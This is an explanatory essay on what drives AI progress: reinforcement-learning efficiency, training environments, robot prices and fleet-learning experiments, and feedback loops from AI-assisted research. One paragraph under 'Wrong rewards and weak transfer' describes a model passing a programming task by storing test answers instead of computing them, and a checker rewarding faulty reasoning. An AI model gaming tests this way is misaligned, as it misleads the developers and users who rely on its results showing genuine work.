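In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, so 14,000 tokens of text contain roughly 40,000 bits that the model did not predict. Most of that is unpredictable detail of little use, so the comparison overstates pre-training's advantage over reinforcement learning. But that advantage grows as tasks get longer. An agent that works for 1.4 million tokens before learning whether it succeeded gets a hundredth as much information per token as one that works for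 14,000.

One argument for reinforcement learning is that a bit of information about a model's own mistakes can be far more useful than a bit of random text. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on only 4 billion tokens, without showing it any worked solutions, and its success rate on primary-school mathematics rose from about 2% to 18%. A few runs on models with this little prior training did not improve at all, depending on the random seed.

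Developers can also score intermediate steps. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards with at least three checkable intermediate signals were worth 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts with a single final score. However, using another model to judge each step increases the compute needed for inference (*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go*, 2026).

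Developers can also avoid generating whole attempts. *PivotRL* (2026) describes a method that starts from recorded solutions and achieves similar accuracy on coding tasks with a quarter as many turns of interaction. NVIDIA used it to train its Nemotron 3 Super model. A fourfold saving would offset two doublings in task length, so developers will need to keep finding such improvements to train on ever longer tasks.

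### The supply of training environments

An environment is the setting in which an agent acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website, together with the tools it can use and the rules for scoring it. Using models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, He and colleagues measured what developers gain from more environments, more tasks and more attempts at each task. They defined the loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate.

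For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, doubling the number of environments cut the removable part of the loss by 25%, doubling the number of tasks cut it by 16%, and doubling the number of attempts cut it by 7%. The order was the same in all 21 tested combinations of model, training method and subject.

The benefit of adding tasks also depended strongly on the number of environments. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. Two runs that used the same number of tokens and the same compute, but divided the data differently, had success rates 14 percentage points apart. A shortage of environments can therefore be a bottleneck that neither more compute nor more tasks will remove.

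Larger models may gain slightly more from a variety of environments. The exponent for environments in mathematics and code rose from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.43 for the largest, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The estimated best number of environments grows as compute to the power of 0.34. If compute for reinforcement learning grew fivefold a year, developers would need about 1.7 times as many environments each year.

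A new industry is trying to supply these environments. According to SemiAnalysis' *the future of meta superintelligence*, Surge AI's established competitors Mercor and Handshake also each have annual recurring revenue of at least $1 billion from human-made data and environments. Fleet, Mechanize and Afterquery, which are barely a year old, each have around $100 million. These figures show strong demand, but not how quickly the supply of good environments can grow or whether their price is falling.

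Models can make environments too. He and colleagues estimate that a developer can add about nine synthetic environments for every real one before performance starts to collapse, but only about three synthetic tasks for every real task. If that holds for larger models, compute can relieve much of the shortage. For Muse Spark 1.2, Meta increased both the compute spent on coding tasks and the variety of environments, according to an announcement that Willison quotes in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

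### Wrong rewards and weak transfer

More compute will not help if the checker rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task. Fifteen are genuine attempts that fail, and the last passes by storing the answers to the tests instead of computing them. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of 3.9, more than twice that of each correct answer in the algebra example. Checking errors already matter most on hard tasks, and the large advantages for rare successes make them matter even more.

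Even an accurate checker may test too little of a model's work. In the mathematics experiments of Khatri and colleagues, the checker tested only the final answer, so an attempt that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning received full reward. Developers can write stricter tests or have another model read the reasoning, but both cost money, and the second model can make mistakes.

Models also tend to improve mainly on tasks similar to those they were trained on. Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, and the models improved steadily on other mathematics tests, from school exercises to competition problems. They hardly improved at programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000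 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming, but not at everything else.

Reinforcement learning transfers weakly to other subjects, but it can leave a model's other abilities intact. Bansal and colleagues found that it barely changed scores on six general tests, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Developers can also train on many subjects at once if they can score answers in each one. Models are therefore likely to improve more slowly at work that no program can check, such as legal advice or management, than at mathematics and code.

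## Cheaper robots and learning from robot fleets

Much physical work, such as putting a phone in its box, is easy to score as a success or failure. But a robot has to make each attempt in real time on hardware that costs money, and a person usually has to put everything back before the next attempt. Cheaper robots would help AI if they made such attempts plentiful.

Optimists expect a feedback loop in which cheaper robots lead to more robots in use, which gather more experience to learn from and so develop better control policies. Better policies increase demand, which lowers the cost of each robot. The loop stops if any of these effects is close to zero. There is more data on prices than on any other part of the loop.

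### Prices and production costs

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker that offered shares in Shanghai in August 2026, has published unusually detailed figures. In 2023 it launched its first humanoid, the full-size H1, and sold five at nearly 600,000 yuan each, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The average price of its humanoids was about 72% lower in the first nine months of 2025, at 167,600 yuan (about $24,000) according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?*.

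Production costs fell much less than prices. Zheng (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, reports that Unitree's gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after production costs, was 87.67% in 2023 and 63.18% in 2025. At those prices, these margins imply that the average production cost fell about 17%, from about 74,000 yuan in 2023 to 62,000 yuan in 2025. Measured in logarithms, lower costs account for a seventh of the fall in price. The rest came from a smaller markup, with the average price falling from eight times the production cost to less than three times.

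If Unitree had been selling the same robot throughout, its price would have fallen mostly because the company gave up profit. It could not do that for long, because selling at cost would cut the 2025 price by another 63%, and any further cut would need cheaper production.

But the two averages cover different robots. The 2023 figure is for five full-size H1s. The mid-sized G1 followed in May 2024 at a starting price of 85,000 yuan and became Unitree's first humanoid delivered at scale, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. Zheng notes that the G1 has a lower price and a lower unit cost than the H1. The average price therefore fell partly because customers bought smaller robots, and even the modest fall in cost may come from building a smaller body, so the averages don't measure how much cheaper an unchanged H1 has become.

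The figures for Unitree's robot dogs are better evidence of cheaper production. KrASIA puts their average price at 27,200 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, down 15.8%. If that drop is measured from the 2024 average, production cost per dog fell by about 25%, since the gross margin also rose from 51.65% to 56.72% over the same period. Unitree's finance chief credits better production processes and cheaper purchasing at higher volumes. A change in the mix of consumer and industrial models sold could also have contributed.

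A humanoid sold at a low starting price may not be able to do a job. The average humanoid sold in 2025 cost about twice the G1's starting price. Unitree's draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), lists dexterous hands as components, separately from the humanoids. A smaller robot also has a shorter reach and usually weaker arms. A warehouse needs a robot with working hands, enough strength and few breakdowns, and none of these averages measures the price of one.

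### Learning curves

A learning curve relates the cost of a product to the number ever made:

cost = c₁ × Q^(−b).

Q is cumulative output, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Q cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, for example, costs fall by 20% per doubling.

Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That is about ten doublings from the original five. The average price fell by about 12% per doubling, and the average production cost by less than 2%. A forecaster could therefore get very different learning rates from Unitree's prices and its costs, and both rates would combine more than one product.

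Robot dogs have a longer record. Unitree sold 2,403 of them in 2022, at an average of 38,600 yuan, and 33,294 over the next three years. Leaving out sales before 2022, the price fell by about 9% with each doubling of cumulative sales. At that rate, halving the price takes more than seven doublings, or about a 160-fold increase. Each doubling requires a company to build as many robots as it has already built, so doublings come quickly after the first five sales and more slowly later.

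Learning curves alone are unlikely to keep the loop going. For sales to grow at a steady percentage rate, yearly sales must double whenever cumulative output doubles. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts the price by 9%, and a price cut of 1% raises sales by 2%. Sales then rise by only 21% each time output doubles. More capable robots, or new reasons to buy them, would have to raise sales by a further 66%.

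Humanoid sales have grown much faster than price alone would explain. They rose from 410 in 2024 to about 5,200 in 2025, while the average price fell by roughly a third. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that humanoids brought in 868 million yuan in 2025, more than half of Unitree's revenue, up from 1.88% in 2023.

Better policies probably didn't drive this demand. The draft prospectus lists research, application development, teaching, cultural performances and services as the main uses of Unitree's humanoids. Unitree also warns that prices could fall if short-term demand, such as for rented robots, weakens. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 68%, compared with an average of 227% a year from 2023 to 2025, and its profit excluding one-off items fell by 53%. A price war would make robots cheaper, but it would be a sign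 of weak demand rather than of the loop working. Unitree plans to spend nearly half of the money it raised on the robots' "brain", so it seems to regard software as a major limit.

### Turning robots in use into training data

A purchased robot helps improve the next policy only if it records what it sees and does, its owner shares the recordings, and a person or software judges the result. The task also has to be worth learning. For example, data from a humanoid dancing at a trade fair would do little to help another one pack phones.

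The value of a cheaper robot depends on how much human work each hour of its experience needs. If a robot costs 167,600 yuan and works 2,000 hours a year for three years, it costs about 28 yuan an hour, compared with an assumed 40 yuan an hour for an operator.

| Human work | Cost per robot-hour | Cost if the robot's price halves | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator steers one robot | 68 yuan | 54 yuan | 21% |
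| One operator looks after four robots | 38 yuan | 24 yuan | 37% |

Cheaper robots save proportionally more when one person can look after several of them. Reinforcement learning and other ways of learning from a robot's own attempts make this possible, because nobody has to demonstrate every movement. In this respect, better learning methods and cheaper hardware reinforce each other.

### Variety of tasks, places and bodies

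More hours of experience help less if the robot keeps seeing the same things. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues found that robots trained by imitation improved at handling new surroundings roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects in their training data. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning, based entirely on simulations. The researchers started with π0.5, a policy that could already handle various household objects, and chose training tasks on which it succeeded about 30% of the time. Each task was to pick up a particular object in a particular room. They trained the policy on between one and 144 of these tasks, then tested it on rooms and objects not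 used in this training.

The researchers compared methods with and without a critic, a separate model that estimates how well each action is likely to turn out. In one method, the robot considers 32 actions and carries out the one the critic rates highest. Another trains the policy to produce actions that the critic rates highly. The method without a critic imitates the robot's own successful attempts.

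Training on a single task made the policy worse at handling other objects. With more tasks, the methods with a critic improved success by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and up to 39 points on new objects. Imitating successful attempts generalised much less well. Practising with many objects helped with both new objects and new rooms, but practising with one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects.

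The gains also depended on whether the new object resembled one used in training. When the robot chose among 32 actions, its success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, mainly once the training tasks included bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. Success with forks and knives stopped improving when the objects added to training no longer resembled them. On LIBERO, another, more varied set of simulated tasks, wider training reduced forgetting but did not produce comparable gains on new tasks.

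These results suggest that a thousand robots repeating one job in one warehouse would be less useful for learning general skills than the same robots spread over many jobs. Falling prices could help by making robots affordable in more settings. But rapid fleet growth may come from demand for robots in a few standard jobs, which provide little variety.

### Two experiments with real fleets

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots. Most of the team work at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, which made the robots. Four robots restocked mock grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The others brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes, tasks that took three to five minutes per attempt.

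The policy first learned by imitating human demonstrations, then from stored data that included earlier failures, and finally from new attempts by the fleet. During the fleet stage, people could take over when a robot needed help. This stage lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of experience.

The table compares this approach with the alternatives. HG-DAgger trains on successful attempts collected while people corrected the robot. RECAP, from the company Physical Intelligence, estimates whether each action was better or worse than expected. It then trains the policy on actions labeled good or bad and prompts it to produce good ones.

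| Method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| New method, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method with fleet experience | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Learning from stored data provided 12 of the 19 points gained over imitation, and the fleet's new experience provided the other seven. The new experience helped almost entirely on the long tasks, because the grocery scores were already near the maximum.

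On the long tasks, human judges scored each step and gave half credit for a step done imperfectly or after one retry, so the average of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of finishing a job. A robot that completed each of six steps with probability 0.91, independently, would complete all six only 57% of the time.

A larger experiment, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 AgiBot robots on five tasks: arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, plugging in a charger and handling a phone, assembling a stool, and packing a phone with its accessories. People first provided demonstrations and corrections. The robots then worked by themselves, while operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

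The policy was trained to imitate successful attempts, and the failed attempts determined which parts of them it was trained on more often. When a robot failed, the training program took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It then searched the successful attempts, which could include those of other robots, for similar moments and trained the policy more often on the actions taken there.

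The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not collected any of the training data. Average success on the five tasks was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections and 97.3% after learning from the fleet's own experience. People steering the same robots remotely averaged about 81%, though individual operators ranged from 25% to 95% on phone packing. The robots' higher final average does not mean that they could beat people using their own hands.

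RECAP averaged 86% on the same tasks. But both experiments used their own versions of RECAP, and the 96-robot study ran only one round of improvement, while the original method used several. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how well RECAP would do with a large fleet and repeated training.

### The return to each added robot

Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of robots, so we cannot tell from their results how much each robot contributed. The 96-robot study compared fleets of different sizes. On phone packing, the policy started at a 79.2% success rate, and training with each fleet size gave the following results.

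| Robots | Success rate | Points gained per added robot | Attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | – | 2.0 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 0.36 | 13 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 0.08 | 20 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 0.10 | 60 |

As the fleet grew, each additional robot raised the success rate by far fewer percentage points, but later gains have to be small because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The number of attempts per failure, which is closer to what factory operators care about, rose about 30-fold while the fleet grew 24-fold, so each additional robot contributed a roughly constant amount on that measure. If that pattern held, a fleet growing at a steady percentage rate would improve reliability at a steady percentage rate, without acceleration.

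The final improvement, from 64 to 96 robots, is uncertain because the policy trained with 96 robots failed only twice in 120 trials. The 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is 0.5% to 6%, which overlaps with the interval for 64 robots.

The smallest fleets made the policy worse. With four or eight robots, success at phone packing fell below its starting rate, and with two robots, success at the charging task fell from 60% to 40%. With 16 robots, success at the charging task reached 97.5%. The small fleets probably collected too few successes to cover the ways the policy failed. A developer may therefore see no benefit until the fleet passes a minimum size, then large gains, then smaller ones. Cheaper robots matter most to developers who are still below that minimum.

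Each robot ran for about the same time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether four robots running 24 times as long would have done as well as 96. An earlier training stage suggests that they might not. When people corrected only one robot, success at stool assembly fell from 63% to 2%, but with four robots it rose to 80%. The researchers suspect that the policy trained with one robot had adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. Hardware also varies a little within a fleet, because even robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear, but the experiment did not test different models.

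Better software helped at least as much as doubling the fleet. On phone packing, 16 robots achieved only 64.2% without the search for moments similar to the failures, while eight robots with the search did better. A forecast of robot progress based only on the number of robots would leave out such gains.

In the stage with human corrections, doubling the fleet from eight to 16 robots raised phone packing only from 65.0% to 67.5% and lowered stool assembly from 80% to 63%. The researchers suggest that people could not watch and correct so many robots effectively. The later stage required less work from each person but still depended on operators, and the whole fleet stopped for an hour during the 96-robot run while they had lunch.

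Breakdowns were a smaller problem. In that run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. The control system restarted the affected robot while the others continued, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. That is good enough for collecting data, but a business with one robot and no technician nearby might find a fault every 35 hours much more troublesome.

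### Simulators and world models

A simulator calculates the result of a robot's movement from programmed rules for mass, friction and collisions. It can reset a scene instantly, detect success exactly and run many copies of the robot at once. In the experiment by Korniak and colleagues, training on 144 tasks took 28,800 attempts. If each attempt took a minute on a real robot, including the reset, a single run would take 480 hours. The team also repeated its runs with different methods and random seeds.

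Simulation lets developers use computing power to train robots, which makes cheap compute more useful to them. But it can also reduce the number of physical robots they need, because simulated practice replaces some real practice, making chips and robots partly substitutes.

A learned world model is trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, so nobody has to write equations for how a shirt folds, for example. But the model is reliable only in situations similar to those in its recordings, and its errors build up because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next.

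Physical contact is difficult for both simulators and world models. A plug that is a millimetre out of place jams instead of sliding in, and the force on it changes almost instantly. Friction depends on dust, moisture and wear, which a simulator may leave out. Cameras often don't show force. A gripper holding a paper cup safely can look nearly the same as one about to crush it, so a world model trained only on video can't reliably distinguish them.

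Systems that succeed in simulation can also fail much more often when conditions change. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports a system that succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on four standard sets of LIBERO tasks but 92.4% on a version that varied the conditions, which means it failed about 76 times as often. Moving from a simulator to a real robot changes many more conditions at once, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives this step particular attention.

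Real robots remain valuable because they show where the simulator is wrong, as with the slippery shrink-wrap in the warehouse example. In that case, robots and chips make each other more useful, even though chips also replace some of the robots. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly developers can find and correct the simulator's errors, which none of these experiments measured.

### The data gap

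Robotics has no body of data comparable to the text on the web, and Nie and colleagues point out that the conditions a robot must handle multiply as factors combine. Ten objects, ten camera positions and ten surfaces make a thousand combinations, and experience with each factor separately does not cover them all.

The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the shortage of robot data a "100,000-year data gap", after the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Chinchilla's smaller training set of 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 72 million hours to read at 250 words a minute, or more than 8,000 years without a break. By comparison, the run with 96 robots collected about 660 robot-hours, and the run with 16 robots collected about 60.

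The gap in hours could close fairly quickly if robots in ordinary use recorded their work. If all 5,632 humanoids that Unitree sold from 2023 to 2025 worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record about 11 million hours annually. After six or seven years, the total would match the time a person would need to read Chinchilla's training text. Reaching Goldberg's 100,000 years would take about 78 years, though a fleet of 440,000 robots working the same hours could do it in one.

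But hours are a crude way to compare robot data with text. A robot's cameras record far more raw data in an hour than a person reads, but most of it repeats what they recorded a minute earlier. The text condenses the knowledge of millions of people on different subjects. The results on objects and rooms suggest that varied data will remain scarce even after robot-hours become plentiful.

Robot policies usually start from models already trained on text and images, so they can recognise a phone charger before they first pick one up. This reduces how much they need to learn from robot data, but they still have to learn how the charger feels and moves.

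Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work. That would start the loop without waiting for a general policy. The speed of the early stages would then depend on engineers and paying customers as well as on cheap chips and robots.

Nie and colleagues try to avoid much of the data collection. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break a few demonstrations into reusable steps, such as grasping a container and checking that it stayed in the gripper. It then chooses and combines these steps in new situations without retraining any model. They propose that future errors follow

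error = E∞ + A·X^(−α),

where X is the amount of verified experience that the robot can still reuse, E∞ is the error that would remain however much it had, and A and α are positive constants. The formula makes reusable experience, rather than total hours, the quantity to scale. It is a hypothesis, and they describe how to test it rather than reporting a fitted curve.

### Learning without touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argued in 2025 that today's humanoids will not become dexterous by watching people. Human hands depend heavily on touch, and developers have no established way to record touch at scale as they do speech and pictures. If he is right, more video and more hours of ordinary robot operation will not make humanoids dexterous, because these data leave out touch.

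The fleet experiments are evidence against the strongest version of that argument. In the 96-robot study, the policy received input from three cameras and readings of the robot's own position, but not from dedicated touch sensors. The robots still tightened screws in 93.3% of trials, inserted plugs in 97.5% and folded shirts in 98.3%. A camera on each wrist can show when a part is misaligned, and a joint that stops short of its target can indirectly reveal contact.

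These were still prepared tasks, in which two-fingered grippers handled known objects that started in arranged positions. Brooks is concerned with the far wider range of things a human hand can do, such as finding a coin in a pocket or feeling that a screw is cross-threaded. Success at packing phones does not show that cameras will be enough for those tasks. His argument is also a reason to doubt that robots with cheap, simple hands will gather the right experience, even in large fleets.

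### From robots to other AI

The claim that robot experience improves AI in general has the least evidence of any step in the argument that these four inputs speed up AI progress. General AI clearly helps robotics, since robot policies are built on models trained on text and images, and Nie and colleagues used a commercial language model, GPT-6 Astra, to direct a robot. But the model's weights stayed fixed, so nothing the robot learned could improve the model at other tasks.

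The same is true of much of the fleet training. During the fleet stage, Wang and colleagues froze the part of the policy that processes images and language and updated only the part that produces movements. Training this way takes less compute and preserves what the model learned earlier, but the fleet's experience could not have improved the policy's general understanding.

Training a whole model on robot experience can weaken its skill with unfamiliar objects. When Korniak and colleagues trained an entire policy on its own successes, it did better on familiar objects, but its success rate with new objects fell by 10.6 points. The rate fell by 2.2 points when they changed only the part that produces movements. These losses make it hard to assume that training on robot experience will improve programming or mathematics.

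Robot experience might still teach a model about cause and effect in ways that text and video cannot. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model with the same compute, giving one robot recordings that include actions and the other only the video, and comparing them on tasks that don't involve robots. None of the fleet experiments made this comparison. They measured how well robots packed phones and brewed tea. Their results are evidence that cheaper robots can speed up robotics, but any benefit to the rest of AI is still conjecture.

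## Feedback from AI output into its own inputs

Coding agents already increase the inputs to later AI by helping AI companies' researchers and earning money that pays for more chips. But such feedback loops may be too weak to keep AI progress accelerating if nothing outside the loops grows, including the number of human researchers.

### The condition for one input

Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises the yearly improvement in efficiency by ε percent. The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level of efficiency, so it changes by about ε − 1 percent. Growth speeds up if ε is above one, slows if it is below one, and stays constant if it equals one.

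Better algorithms affect later improvements through two loops. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, which is a direct effect. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.5%, the loop through AI has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two loops add up, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

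direct effect + (elasticity of capability to efficiency × elasticity of improvement to capability) > 1.

If the direct effect is also 0.4, the total is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 13%. Without the loop through AI, each doubling would lower it by 34%. A loop too weak to cause acceleration can therefore still make growth slow much more gradually. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.5 rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by 9%.

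The direct effect is unlikely to be enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

### How weak loops combine

With several growing inputs, each can affect how fast the others grow. Suppose that algorithms and compute have the following effects on each other.

| A 1% rise in | Raises yearly algorithmic improvement by | Raises yearly additions to compute by |
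|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Compute | 0.6% | 0.5% |

These four numbers form the feedback matrix. Neither input can sustain acceleration on its own, because 0.7 and 0.5 are both below one. The loop from algorithms to compute and back is weaker still, with a strength of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

If algorithmic efficiency rises by 3% and compute by 2%, yearly algorithmic improvement rises by 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.3%, and yearly additions to compute rise by 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2%. Both figures are 1.1 times the original increases, and 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Because it exceeds one, the yearly additions rise by a larger percentage than the inputs, so both growth rates go up. The other eigenvalue, 0.1, belongs to a mixture in which one input rises while the other falls, and it has little influence in the long run.

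Larger changes show the same thing.

| Change | Growth rate of algorithms | Growth rate of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 8× better, compute unchanged | 0.54× | 2.30× |
| Compute 4× larger, algorithms unchanged | 2.30× | 0.50× |
| Both | 1.23× | 1.15× |

Growth in either input slows if the other stays fixed, but speeds up if both grow. This requires no interaction term, because each figure in the last row is the product of the two above it.

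Algorithms' feedback on themselves falls short of one by 0.3, and compute's feedback on itself falls short by 0.5. With two inputs, growth accelerates if the loop through both is stronger than the product of these gaps, which is 0.15. The loop has a strength of 0.24, so it does. If better algorithms attracted only half as much new compute, the loop's strength would fall to 0.12 and growth would slow down.

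*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory behind this condition. The theory is the strongest formal version of the four-input claim because it doesn't require any input to be powerful enough to drive progress by itself. Suppose there are four inputs, and a 1% rise in any one of them raises its own yearly additions by 0.5% and the additions to each of the others by 0.2%. If all four rise by 1%, the yearly additions to each rise by 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1%. With only three inputs, the figure is 0.9%, so adding the fourth changes growth from slowing down to speeding up.

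But if robots, the fourth input, benefit from progress in chips, data and algorithms without contributing to any of them, the largest eigenvalue in this example drops back to 0.9. The lack of evidence that robot experience improves other AI therefore matters a great deal, unless robots contribute in another way, such as by building chip factories.

The condition also holds only for the present. If one of the elasticities falls as its loop runs, acceleration can stop.

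### How much AI contributes to AI research

People who work at AI companies report large gains from using AI. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

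Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, because a long program may run an experiment that produces nothing useful.

Results from direct comparisons with people are mixed. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

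METR also measured what more spending on AI research achieves by having agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so its exact level is uncertain, but it suggests that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then struggle. If so, running more of them would add little.

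OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it finds the agents worth running. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. The increase shows how fast use has grown, but not how much research came out of it.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition so that they can compare it with such evidence:

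return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the logarithmic growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the logarithmic growth of research effort. Assuming that efficiency and effort each triple every year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

For the last factor, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle factor, the extra research effort from one more ECI point, must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

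The threshold makes sense if we follow a single step. An extra ECI point takes about 17% more algorithmic efficiency. With a return to research of one, efficiency can keep growing at the same rate from there only if research effort also rises by 17%. So the better model has to supply at least that much extra effort. (The 15% and the 17% are the same quantity, measured in logarithms and as an ordinary percentage.)

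Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. If AI went from having no effect on productivity to quadrupling it over those 16 points, each point added ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a current loop strength of about 0.56. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

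The conclusion can change with a single assumption.

| Assumption changed | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | No |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Research effort grows sixfold a year | 25% | 9% | No |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | No |
| AI speeds up only labour, a third of research spending | 15% | 3% | No |
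| All of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | Yes |

A tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms, including post-training, is a guess from Epoch AI's essay on software progress. Faster growth in research effort is plausible because agent use at OpenAI has grown rapidly. This would raise the threshold, because developers would have needed more effort to achieve the same progress. The labour share comes from an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model.

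The last row is especially important for the near future. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the gain per point, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that gain to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The calculation also mixes figures from two models. The fourfold estimate is for Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead is Opus 4.8's. It also assumes that algorithms and compute have the same effect on capability, which conflicts with the evidence that some algorithmic gains depend on scale.

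Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain from spending, by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. Estimates of that relative value from older experiments range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, developers would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. Developers have not published the share they spend on running AI.

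### What full automation would change

If AI did all the research, the loop could be stronger than 0.56. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the simplest model assumes that better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, the strength of the loop equals the return to research. The test is then whether algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown.

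Cunningham and colleagues assume equal growth, which implies a return of exactly one, the threshold for acceleration. Forethought estimates that AI software doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cognitive research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate implies acceleration, but much of the range is below one, so Forethought gives software alone only about a 50% chance of accelerating.

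Past growth may also be a poor guide to what a sudden increase in AI researchers would achieve, because past research teams mostly grew over years and had time to learn from earlier results. A thousand agents cannot finish a chain of ten experiments a thousand times faster if each experiment depends on the result of the last, and they may all have the same ideas.

### Revenue and investment as a source of compute

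Revenue from better AI can also pay for AI's inputs. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some, such as Anthropic. When they add money to the model, it has three feedback channels, and progress accelerates only if the channels' strengths sum to more than one. The first channel is AI's help with research. The second is revenue spent on training compute and data, and the third is revenue spent on the compute that researchers use for experiments and for running AI agents.

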